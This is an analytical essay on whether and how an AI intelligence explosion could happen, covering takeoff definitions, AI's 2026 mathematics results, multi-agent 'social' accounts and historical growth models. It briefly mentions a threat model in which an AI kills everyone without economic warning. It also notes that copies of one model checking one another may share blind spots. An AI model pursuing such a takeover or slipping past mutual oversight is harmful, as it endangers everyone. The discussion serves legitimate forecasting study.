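In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of "slow takeoff" based on world output rather than intelligence. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, the definition counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year. At the roughly normal rate of 3 per cent, doubling takes 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be an economic upheaval.

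Christiano reasoned that very powerful AI should come before incredibly powerful AI. If the latter can make the economy grow by 100 per cent a year, something less impressive should make it grow by perhaps 50 per cent, probably years earlier. History mostly supports this pattern. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, although estimates of output that long ago are very uncertain. The Industrial Revolution was not an exception, because a slower doubling came before it.

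The definition can misclassify progress in AI, because output is a late and indirect sign of it. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. If the AI part starts at 0.1 per cent of the economy and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows by 3 per cent, the whole economy grows by 4 per cent in the first year, then by 12, 80 and 432 per cent. The AI part grows at a constant rate, but anyone watching total output would see very little for two years and then a sudden leap. Yudkowsky has a more basic objection, because he expects that growth could stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI kills everyone, in which case economic data would give no warning.

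The word "slow" has caused confusion too. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* 

is the title of another post, whose author proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead, because people hear "slow" and assume that powerful AI is a long way off. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a 2023 article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares such a takeoff to Mount Everest. Its face is continuous, with no point much higher than the points a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The article describes a forecast by Tom Davidson in which AI goes from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. A gradual takeoff like this can still be an intelligence explosion, since nothing in the feedback loop requires a sudden jump.

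A loop can also start explosively and then slow down, because some improvements can be made only once. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Suppose that r is 2 for the first three doublings of software, which take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and then falls to 0.5 because the easy ideas have run out. The next three doublings take about 6, 12 and 24 months. Software becomes eight times better in just over a year, but the next eightfold improvement takes three and a half years.

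Davidson and colleagues consider a larger version of this plausible. In their "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after a thousandfold gain, or about ten doublings, and further progress then depends on better chips and more factories. They equate that gain to one jump the size of GPT-3 to GPT-4. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, cite an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold gain could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

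A burst can reasonably be called an explosion even if it ends, since ordinary explosions end when the fuel runs out. The ten-doubling case has both feedback and acceleration, although it may not produce superintelligence. The term is harder to justify for only two or three doublings, because a few lucky discoveries could produce the same curve without any feedback.

### Mathematics in 2026

Chan and colleagues note that AI could become superhuman in narrow areas, such as mathematics or hacking, long before it became superhuman in general. By late 2026 this had happened in mathematics. The leading models at the time still had ordinary weaknesses. GPT-6, for example, failed some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people could complete in hours or days.

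The wave began with the many problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, which were still the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes in August, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026) reports that the papers fully solved 63 per cent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which is normal for research at this level.

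One paper concerned the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas nobody had previously proved any fixed bound below 1. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's Claude models, proved the full hypothesis.

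djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had fallen in six months. The earlier record for a whole year was four, so the pace was 16 times the previous best. Nor was AI only good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, these made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. But a fixed list can't measure an explosion for long. At the same pace, the other 68 problems would be gone in little more than a year, and the count would then stop rising even if AI kept improving.

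### A burst of results or a feedback loop?

A surge in results doesn't require a feedback loop. A model that can solve a tenth of all known open problems might solve hundreds of them in its first month and almost none in its second, because the remaining problems are too hard for it. Monthly results would spike, even though the model's ability rose only once, when its developers trained it.

OpenAI's release looks a good deal like this. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that almost all of the results came from a single agent given a single prompt. OpenAI tried the model on about 4,000 problems, and Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took about three hours of computing, costing very roughly $100 to $1,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, the total was at most about $4 million. OpenAI was applying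 a new ability to a large stock of problems that nobody had been able to attack so cheaply before.

The results could still feed back into AI if they made computing faster. The *OpenAI Math Collection (2026)* lists a method for multiplying n-by-n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices. For n = 10,000, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, whereas n^2.25 is a billion. But the formula leaves out a constant factor, which may be so large that the new method is faster only for matrices bigger than anyone uses. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. His example is a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, which replaces a factor of log n with log n to the power 0.9999999999999. For a trillion numbers,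 that saves less than a trillionth of the work.

Aaronson nevertheless has no doubt that some of the ideas would have practical uses once the relevant mathematicians understood them. That feedback loop would have a long delay, unless AI did the understanding as well. In 2022, an AI designed a more efficient algorithm for matrix multiplication, which Ord counts as a minor example of AI helping with AI research.

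Training offers a shorter route. Computer-checked proofs are well suited to reinforcement learning, and 42 per cent of OpenAI's 372 results came with a complete computer-checked proof. If a company trained its next model on such proofs, and that model proved harder theorems, the result would be a feedback loop within mathematics. Something similar happened in the board game Go in 2017. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. Within three days, it could win 100 games to nil against the program that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Each round of play improved the program, but only at Go.

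Mathematical results also help produce other results, even if the AI stays the same. djbinder points out that mathematics is cumulative, unlike Go, because a proved theorem stays proved. Four other papers in OpenAI's release cite its result on the Riemann zeros, and the proof about which equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new theorems from the release. Older human work helped too. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer says he found one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two completely different problems.

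This would become a chain reaction like the one in Fermi's reactor only if each new theorem made possible, on average, more than one further theorem that the same AI couldn't otherwise have proved. A few citations don't establish that. One test would be to give the same model all the new theorems and let it try the unsolved problems again. If it solved more with each round, mathematical knowledge would be growing explosively while the model's intelligence stayed the same. If only a newly trained model did better, the gain would have come from AI research.

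The 2026 wave is therefore better described as a burst of results than as an intelligence explosion in mathematics. A burst of the same size in machine learning would be different, because developers could use better training methods directly on the next model. Skill at proving theorems might carry over to machine learning research, since both involve long chains of reasoning. But a computer can check a finished proof without training anything, while testing a new training method often requires an expensive run.

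## Can an intelligence explosion be social?

People who forecast a software explosion mostly estimate how many copies of an AI researcher the chips can run and how fast each copy thinks. They pay less attention to how the copies work with one another or with people. On the social account, this cooperation is what matters, because an organised group becomes more intelligent rather than any single mind. An explosion could then be under way even if no AI system is superintelligent on its own. To show that one is, defenders of this account need evidence that such groups are becoming more intelligent and that the gains help to produce further gains.

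### The argument that it is already here

The best-known recent version of this argument is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), a paper of a few pages that also appeared in *Science*. All three authors belong to a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence. They think the picture of one giant mind improving itself is "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption", and they argue roughly as follows.

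1. Intelligence has many dimensions and depends on relations between minds. Even "human scale" is unclear, because human intelligence is already a property of groups.
2. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, do better than other models because they simulate an argument between several points of view. Nobody trained them to do this.
3. Earlier jumps in intelligence, such as those that came with language and writing, created larger social units of thought. They did not upgrade individual brains.
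4. Developers train language models on the record of what people have said to one another, so AI continues the series.
5. People and AI agents now work in mixed teams, or "centaurs". An agent can also copy itself, give the copies different subtasks and recombine the results.

They conclude that more powerful AI will come from richer societies of people and machines, and that intelligence will grow "like a city". They say the explosion "is already here", in a sense, in the debates inside reasoning models, the human-AI teams (centaurs) of the knowledge professions, the agents that copy themselves and collaborate, and the questions about how to govern all this.

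The case that an intelligence explosion can be social is strongest as a description of how AI gets built. No person or model at a leading laboratory could produce the next model alone. The work takes researchers, coding agents, chip suppliers, people who write training tasks and paying customers. An AI that took over the research would probably run as thousands of copies that had to divide up the work, so even Good's ultraintelligent machine might turn out to be an organisation.

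But the five steps only identify what would explode, not whether its growth feeds on itself or is speeding up. The paper gives no growth rate, measure of collective intelligence or starting date. It is also inconsistent about the timing, since its title refers to the "next" explosion. In its account of agents that copy themselves, an agent with a hard problem creates a small society, whose members create smaller ones for the subproblems, and each society dissolves once it has solved its problem. This applies more intelligence to one problem, but leaves the agents no better equipped for the next unless something outlives the society, such as a tool, a method or training data for the next model.

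### Engelbart, the global brain and the trouble with corporations

The engineer Douglas Engelbart had centred his work on the missing loop decades earlier. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he argued for improving the whole system of a trained person with their language, methods and tools. He later spoke of the "collective IQ" of organisations and divided their work into three levels. Level A is the ordinary work, level B improves how people do A, and level C improves how they do B. Engelbart wanted people who build collaboration tools to use them to build the next ones, a strategy he called bootstrapping. In 1968 his laboratory publicly demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and shared on-screen editing.

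This is a feedback loop, but it did not run away. Yudkowsky explained why in a 2008 post, *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive*. A mouse makes its inventors a little faster at their desks but does not improve their brains. In terms of the Chicago reactor, k was too low. AI tools might strengthen the loop because they can do some of the inventing themselves.

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen of Brussels has defended a larger version since the 1990s, in which people and computers together form a "global brain" with the internet as its nervous system. With Johan Bollen, he proposed that web links should grow stronger when people follow them, as connections between neurons do with use. His reply to Chalmers, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), argues that an isolated AI could never start an explosion, because intelligence depends on a body, a society and an environment. This is a fair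 objection to an isolated machine, but it is much weaker against current agents, which already have tools, computers to control and people to talk to.

Evans and colleagues point to corporations and states, which already act with a collective agency that no member fully controls. But corporations and states have existed for centuries, and they are not superintelligent. A company can build an airliner, which no individual could do, but it is far from superhuman at everything. On many tasks a group is no better than its best member, and sometimes it is worse. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from several strong young players.

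Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence deals with this by including a system of many smaller minds only if it vastly outperforms every existing system, companies and states included, across many very general fields. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a "MegaEarth" with today's communication technology and a million times the population. If one person in ten billion is a genius of Einstein's rank, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them at once. Its science would probably advance much faster than ours, even if nobody there were cleverer than the cleverest people alive today.

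The objection from corporations is therefore a good reason to doubt that organisation alone is enough. It applies less well to groups made of software, because no company can copy its best engineer ten thousand times overnight or make its whole staff think twice as fast by buying new chips. Bostrom also suggests that a tightly integrated group could eventually become one mind, in which case the social account and the standard picture might describe two stages of the same process.

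### Debate inside a model

The second step of the argument has the most direct evidence. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with ordinary models of comparable size on 8,262 problems. The researchers used another AI model to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer, a shift to another viewpoint, or a clash of views. After adjusting for length, questions with answers were about 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning than in its ordinary counterpart's, and shifts of viewpoint were 21 points more common. Both appeared more often on harder problems.

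To test whether the conversation helps, the team altered the internal activity of a small model that imitates DeepSeek-R1. They split the activity into 32,768 "features" and picked one that responds to words like "Oh!" when speakers take turns. They then gave the model 1,024 arithmetic puzzles, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, for which one answer is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Amplifying the feature raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, while suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent.

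A doubling is a large effect, but the control experiment makes the social reading less convincing. Amplifying a random conversational feature helped only about 4 percentage points more than amplifying a random non-conversational one. Most of the 28-point gain therefore seems to come from something specific to the surprise feature. With that feature amplified, the model checked its result against the target about six more times per puzzle. On tasks where trying many combinations helps, a habit of stopping to think "Oh, wait" could help a great deal without involving a second mind.

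In a further experiment, the team rewarded small models during training only for correct answers in the right format, and the models began to question and contradict themselves. A model that first studied worked solutions written as dialogues reached 38 per cent accuracy after 40 steps of training, compared with 28 per cent when it studied monologues instead. For a second model, the figures were 40 and 18 per cent by step 150. But the first model eventually reached the same accuracy without studying any worked solutions first, and its shifts of viewpoint became rarer after about step 160, once it could find answers without them.

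In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark takes the results as a sign that models must represent "other perspectives or other minds" to solve hard problems. That may be true, but representing other minds is different from containing them. The study's AI judge could estimate quite accurately how many people had spoken in a transcript of a real debate, but it would presumably also find several speakers in a Shakespeare play, which one person wrote. The voices inside a reasoning model share one set of parameters and any blind spots that come with it. Kim and colleagues decline to "take sides" on whether they found a simulated society or one mind simulating a discussion. Evans and colleagues make a stronger claim, that conversation "causally accounts for" the large models' advantage. This goes too far, because the direct intervention was on a small model with one kind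 of puzzle.

Whichever description is right, an internal debate ends when the model answers. The debate makes the model better at the next problem only if training preserves the result.

### Are groups more intelligent than their members?

Anita Woolley and colleagues tested 699 people in groups of two to five for *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). The groups solved puzzles, brainstormed, negotiated and made moral judgements together. Those that did well at one task tended to do well at the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for about 43 per cent of the variation, much as a general factor does in individual IQ tests. A group's score on this factor correlated only weakly with its members' average intelligence (0.15) and somewhat more with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups did worse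 when a few people did most of the talking.

Later work is divided. Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a single factor. Riedl, Woolley and colleagues (2021) then pooled 22 studies covering 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and it depended more on how members worked together than on their individual skill. Organisation probably matters, but researchers still dispute how much. A collective factor only means that some groups are consistently better than others, not that groups outdo their best members, let alone that they keep getting better.

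AI allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can give a team and a lone agent the same model and the same budget. Tran and Kiela (2026) did this in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require several facts in a row. They compared a lone agent with five kinds of team, and limited the number of tokens (word fragments) each system could use for thinking. In one kind of team, the relay, each agent takes a step and passes a message to the next. In another, the debate, two agents answer and criticise each other, and a third decides. The figures are average accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

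| Thinking tokens allowed | Lone agent | Relay | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The teams won only when the budget was too small for useful reasoning. Tran and Kiela explain this with a theorem from information theory. Let C be everything a lone agent can see, M the messages that a team passes on, and Y the correct answer. Because the team makes M out of C,

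I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't contain more about the answer than the material it summarises. The theorem assumes that the lone agent makes perfect use of what it sees, which real models don't. When the researchers replaced 70 per cent of the text with random words, the relay did better than the lone agent.

The theorem also assumes that the team has no information that the lone agent lacks. People in a hospital or a company know different things, and they work as a group largely to combine that knowledge. A team of copies reading the same question has no separate knowledge to combine. These experiments are therefore a poor test of the mixed societies that Evans and colleagues have in mind, though they are a fair test of copies that share a text.

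On practical tasks, the benefit of using a team of agents varies widely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim cited earlier) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and forms of organisation with equal computation. Compared with a lone agent, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better at financial analysis, which splits easily into parts. At planning, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 per cent. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a lone agent could solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. This is a problem for the social account because lone agents keep improving.

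A thousand copies of one model might in any case act as one mind. Suppose that N agents each estimate some quantity, and that their errors have a correlation of ρ with one another. Averaging their answers is then worth as much as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent opinions. For 1,000 agents with a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. At 0.1 it is still only about ten. Copies remain very useful for dividing up work, because a thousand of them can run a thousand experiments whether or not they think alike. But they add labour much more readily than they add judgement.

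### Do agents on Moltbook learn from one another?

Evans and colleagues see "embryonic glimpses" of a society of agents in Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Moltbook reported over 2.8 million registered agents within three weeks of its launch in January 2026, although *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counted only about 185,000 active ones in Moltbook's first eight months. People may also be behind some of the accounts. The agents resemble a society in that their activity has many of the same statistical regularities as human forums. For a society to become more intelligent, however, its members would have to learn from one another, or the society would have to preserve what they discover.

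Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for such learning. They took agents' posts in batches and checked whether each new batch moved towards the previous batch's highest-voted posts and away from its lowest-voted ones. The posts moved no more in that direction than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on a post also didn't make an agent's later posts more like it.

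Agents on Moltbook had little conversation to learn from. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found that 93 per cent of 1.55 million comments were separate responses to a post, with no threaded exchange. The average number of comments per post fell from 31.7 to 1.7 within three weeks. In *Superminds Test* (2026), the network's joint accuracy on hard problems in mathematics and science was 0.14 per cent, roughly a hundredth of what one leading model achieved alone, mainly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments. These results show that Moltbook is a bad place to get an answer, but they provide little evidence about what the same agents could do if somebody organised them.

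A group can also change without any of its members learning, as species do under natural selection. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that Moltbook's forums developed increasingly distinct vocabularies over 100 days, even though long-standing agents did not change how they wrote. Newcomers joined forums that already suited them, and those that fitted in stayed active for longer. Selection of this kind could in principle make a society more intelligent, but nothing suggests that it favoured agents that were right here, only those that wrote like their neighbours.

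Sharing "skills", small packages of instructions and code, is a more promising way for agents to improve one another than conversation. Agents can install them from a marketplace that offered more than 3,000 by February. A working skill remains useful whether or not anyone discusses it, so it could outlast the agent that wrote it and help agents write new ones. Tests of agents' posts would miss this. Sharing skills is close to what Engelbart had in mind, although it would still need skills that make agents better at writing skills.

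### Can a lone machine design a better one?

A mathematical result appears to support the social account. *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) argues that a machine working alone can't design one more intelligent than itself, at least under certain assumptions, but that machines working together might.

Alexander measures a machine's intelligence with ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a sequence that can continue past infinity. After all the whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and much later ω × 2, ω² and so on. A computer program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, one that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for all the whole numbers stands for ω. In general, a program stands for the first ordinal above all those whose programs it prints. Writing programs for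 ever larger ordinals takes creativity and an eye for patterns, so Alexander defines a machine's intelligence as the first ordinal above every one for which it knows a program.

1. Machine A designs machine B, so A knows B's code. A also knows that everything B believes about mathematics is true.
2. A can therefore write a program, P, that runs B and prints every ordinal program that B would ever recognise.
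3. All of these are genuine, because B is never wrong. P therefore stands for an ordinal larger than any that B knows.
4. A knows that P is genuine too, so A is more intelligent than B.

Each generation is therefore less intelligent than the one before. A sequence of ordinals cannot decrease forever, so the chain of designers must end.

Suppose two machines, S and T, each write half of a new machine's code and keep their half secret from the other. Neither knows the whole code, so the proof no longer applies and the new machine could be more intelligent than both. Alexander compares this to a biological principle according to which no line of organisms can reproduce asexually forever. His argument removes the obstacle but doesn't show that the new machine would be more intelligent.

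The assumption about truthfulness is the least likely to hold. A laboratory has a complete copy of the model it trains, so in a sense it knows the code. But it has no proof that everything the model believes about mathematics is true, and it usually knows that some of it is false. A lone machine that trained its successor by the same trial and testing would be equally unsure, so the theorem would not apply to it and it would need no collaborator.

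The measure also ignores time. Alexander's idealised machines have unlimited time to work out the consequences of what they know, so A can outrank B by simulating it, however slowly. A could still outrank B even if it took a million years to do what B does in an afternoon. The measure would therefore not capture Solomonoff's explosion of speed.

The exception depends on secrecy and has little to do with society. If S and T pooled what they knew, they would together know the whole code and, given the same certainty about truthfulness, by the theorem the pair would again rank above what it created. A society that shared its knowledge freely would therefore be in the same position as a lone machine.

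### Plural does not mean slow or safe

The social account could borrow a growth rate from cities. Suppose that a society of N agents produces output in proportion to N^β and spends it all on adding more agents. Then

dN/dt = c × N^β

where c is a constant. The growth rate, c × N^(β − 1), rises only if β is above 1, so β has the same role here as r has for software. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found in 2007 that the number of new patents in American cities rose with population to the power of about 1.27. A city twice as large therefore had about 2.4 times as many. If societies of agents behaved like this, their growth would be hyperbolic. Later researchers have found that such exponents depend on where one draws the city limits, and Evans and colleagues offer no figure for agents.

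The little evidence about agents suggests that token use per agent eventually rises as teams grow. *The Mythical Man-Month*, a classic 1975 book on software projects, warned that adding people to a late project makes it later. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found something similar in teams of agents that built web applications. Token use per agent fell until a team had about eight members and then rose. Token use doesn't measure the quality of the work, so this result can't settle whether β is above 1. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) compares agent systems to firms, which also have both economies and diseconomies of scale. Firms have found ways to grow well past eight people, and teams of agents may too.

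A plural explosion would not necessarily be gentle. Evans and colleagues worry that fear of a single mind leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist", and they would rather build institutions in which AI systems check one another. They don't claim that a society of agents would be safe without such institutions. On 6 May 2010, many competing trading programs helped to send American share prices down by several per cent within minutes, before most of the loss reversed. No single mind directed the crash, and it happened too fast for people to intervene at each step. In Kim and Gu's experiments, teams of agents working independently multiplied errors about 17-fold, compared with about fourfold for teams with a coordinator that checked the work.

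Checks and balances also need parties that don't all make the same mistakes. Evans and colleagues compare the institutions they describe to a courtroom, which works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. If copies of one model filled all three roles, the judge and jury could easily miss a mistake by the attorney.

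## Can it be informational, and has it happened before?

On the informational account, an intelligence explosion is an explosion of knowledge that people or machines can store, copy and act on. Unlike the social account, it does not require an intelligent group. A method of making steel counts as knowledge whether it is stored in a smith's memory, a handbook or the parameters of a neural network. An invention that changes how knowledge travels, such as writing, could therefore start an intelligence explosion without changing people's brains. If that is right, explosions have probably happened before, and there are thousands of years of evidence about how they begin and end.

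### Proposed earlier explosions

In 1995, the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith argued that life became more complex through a few major transitions, which changed how organisms store information and pass it on. Genes that had copied themselves independently became linked in chromosomes, single-celled organisms gave rise to multicellular ones, and some insects formed colonies. The last transition on their list is from primate societies to human ones, which have language. With language, people can tell anyone anything they can put into words, whereas genes pass mostly from parent to child.

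Chimpanzees learn to use tools from one another, but they seldom improve on what they learn. Language and careful imitation allow humans to build on earlier methods. Children copy adults closely, somebody occasionally finds a better method, and the next generation starts from there. The psychologist Michael Tomasello called this the cultural ratchet, because it moves forward without slipping back. Evans and colleagues count it among several earlier "intelligence explosions", after the growth of primate groups and before writing, law and bureaucracy. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy, and they argue that the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

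Their co-author Agüera y Arcas goes back much further in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). According to Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, and dates the "human intelligence explosion" to when people began living together in societies. He also describes an experiment that started with random bytes and a programming language of only eight instructions. After a few million interactions, self-copying programs appeared and became more complex. Berkman Klein Center's *What Is Intelligence?*, an announcement of a talk on the book, presents the origin of life, the major transitions, earlier intelligence explosions and AI as stages of one process, "computational symbiogenesis", named after the merging of separate organisms into a new one.

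All of these changed how information is carried, but that doesn't necessarily make them explosions. Complex cells existed for roughly a billion years before the first animals. A ratchet only prevents knowledge from being lost, so if every generation added one good idea, knowledge would keep growing at a constant rate. For an explosion, existing knowledge must also make the next discovery come sooner.

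Writing and printing left better records, though these don't settle the question. The Sumerians began to write shortly before 3000 BC, near the end of the millennium in which AI Impacts found an unusually sudden rise in world output. But most of the earliest tablets are administrative records, such as lists of grain and workers, so a larger economy may have led to writing rather than the reverse. European presses had printed about 12 million books by 1500, more than scribes in western Europe had copied in the previous thousand years. Yet by then China had been printing for centuries without an industrial revolution. This suggests that a new way of carrying knowledge isn't enough to cause an explosion, though it may be necessary.

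### How fast information has grown

There are actual measurements for digital technology. *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity* (Hilbert and López, 2012) added up what 60 kinds of technology, from books to graphics chips, could store, transmit and compute between 1986 and 2007. It adjusted for compression, counting each file as the smallest number of bits that could hold it.

| | Growth per year, 1986–2007 | Doubling time |
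|---|---|---|
| World economy | 6% | 12 years |
| Broadcasting | 7% | 10 years |
| Storage | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
| General-purpose computing | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Special-purpose computing | 86% | 1.1 years |

Total computing capacity grew faster than exponentially. The totals imply growth of about 63 per cent a year from 1986 to 1993, 87 per cent from 1993 to 2000, and 95 per cent from 2000 to 2007. There was also a feedback loop, since engineers use computers to design better chips. This would count as an intelligence explosion if the term meant only accelerating growth in the capacity to process information.

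But the capacity grew about 270,000-fold in 21 years, and nobody thinks the world became 270,000 times better at solving problems. By 2007, general-purpose computers had only 3 per cent of the capacity. Most of the rest was in graphics chips, which at the time mainly drew pictures on screens. Hilbert and López say they measured what the technology could do, not what people did with it or how much of the information was unique.

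One of their comparisons shows how much that matters. They estimate that the DNA in an adult's 60 trillion cells amounts to about 10^22 bytes, some 30 times what all the world's devices could store in 2007, but nearly all of those cells contain the same DNA. A single copy has three billion pairs of letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes, roughly what fits on a CD. Building a body requires the other copies, but they add almost no information.

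The digital decades also weaken the account, because world economic growth did not speed up during them. After inflation, the world economy grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and by an average of 2.65 per cent a year from 2015 to 2022. Economic output is a crude measure of knowledge, and it leaves out much of the value of free services such as Wikipedia. New technologies can also take decades to affect productivity, as electricity did. Even so, if information alone drove an explosion, the fastest growth in information ever recorded should have had a larger effect on the economy.

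### Language models as a cultural technology

A language model does more with information than a disk does. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) points out that knowledge can pass from one mind to another only through something outside both, such as speech, a diagram or a demonstration. Cultural technologies such as writing, printing and sound recording change how that happens. Shalizi puts language models in the same category and regards them as a new form of information retrieval rather than as minds.

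*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) calls the debate about models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". It argues that a person who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model learned from, and with the people who rated its answers. The paper compares this to a market price, which summarises what millions of buyers and sellers know without any of them seeing the whole. Like a library catalogue, a model helps people find texts, but it can also combine them, change their style or apply them to a new case. The effects could be as large as those of print or bureaucracy, which helped to transform society in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

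They can hold these views without believing in an intelligence explosion. They reject the idea that current models will grow into superintelligent agents, and they leave open how large the effects will be. But James Evans co-wrote both this paper and the one that declares the explosion "already here", and the two papers are compatible. If print caused an explosion of knowledge, and language models are to thinking what print was to books, the models might cause another.

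Farrell and colleagues also give a reason to doubt this. They argue that cultural technologies transmit what people discover: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." In 2025 they judged that AI systems were still very far from the human ability to build new models of the world and revise them as evidence comes in.

Mathematics has since become a clear counterexample to part of that judgement. Alpöge and Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which no library had contained. Models also don't have to rely on the texts they learned from to judge what is true, because a proof checker can verify whether an argument is valid. They still learned their mathematics from people, so they remain a cultural technology in Shalizi's sense, but they also make discoveries, which a printing press cannot do. This strengthens the informational case.

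### When more people meant more ideas

The best historical evidence for a feedback loop comes from the growth of population. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted 2,000 years of population estimates to

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

where y is the number of people and s and B are constants. With B above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and von Foerster's group gave the date of infinite population as Friday, 13 November 2026. That Friday has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive.

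The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why population might have followed such a curve.

1. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention without using it up. The growth rate of technology A is therefore proportional to population: (dA/dt)/A = g × p, where g is a constant.
2. For most of history, better technology produced more people rather than richer ones, because families grew until food ran short again. Population therefore rises with technology: p is proportional to A^k, where k is a positive constant.
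3. By step 2, population grows k times as fast as technology, so (dp/dt)/p = k × g × p.

Doubling the population therefore doubles the growth rate. This is a purely informational explosion. More people have more ideas, which make it possible to feed more people, without anyone becoming more intelligent.

Kremer tested the model on places that lost contact with one another when the seas rose at the end of the last ice age. By 1500, the largest region (Europe, Asia and Africa combined) had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island, near Tasmania, had died out thousands of years before. This order fits the model, but there are only five cases, and the regions differed in other ways. Europe and Asia, for example, had most of the large animals that people could domesticate.

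The loop broke in the twentieth century. Population growth peaked at just over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and had fallen to about 1 per cent by 2020. Kremer's second step had stopped working because people had fewer children as they became richer. Knowledge kept growing, but it no longer made the number of thinkers grow faster and faster.

An AI that does research would repair that link. Profits would buy chips, the chips would run more AI researchers, and their discoveries would bring in more profits. This loop could also run much faster than Kremer's, because companies train a new model in months, while what Ord calls the generation time in Kremer's loop includes the roughly 20 years it takes to raise a child. The population record is evidence that this kind of accelerating growth is possible, but also that one broken link can end it while many ideas remain to be found.

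Growth in total output kept accelerating for a little longer than population growth did. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a version of von Foerster's equation with random shocks to world output since 10,000 BC. His preferred value of B is 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent. In the model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047, and the chance that it never does is about 10^−69.

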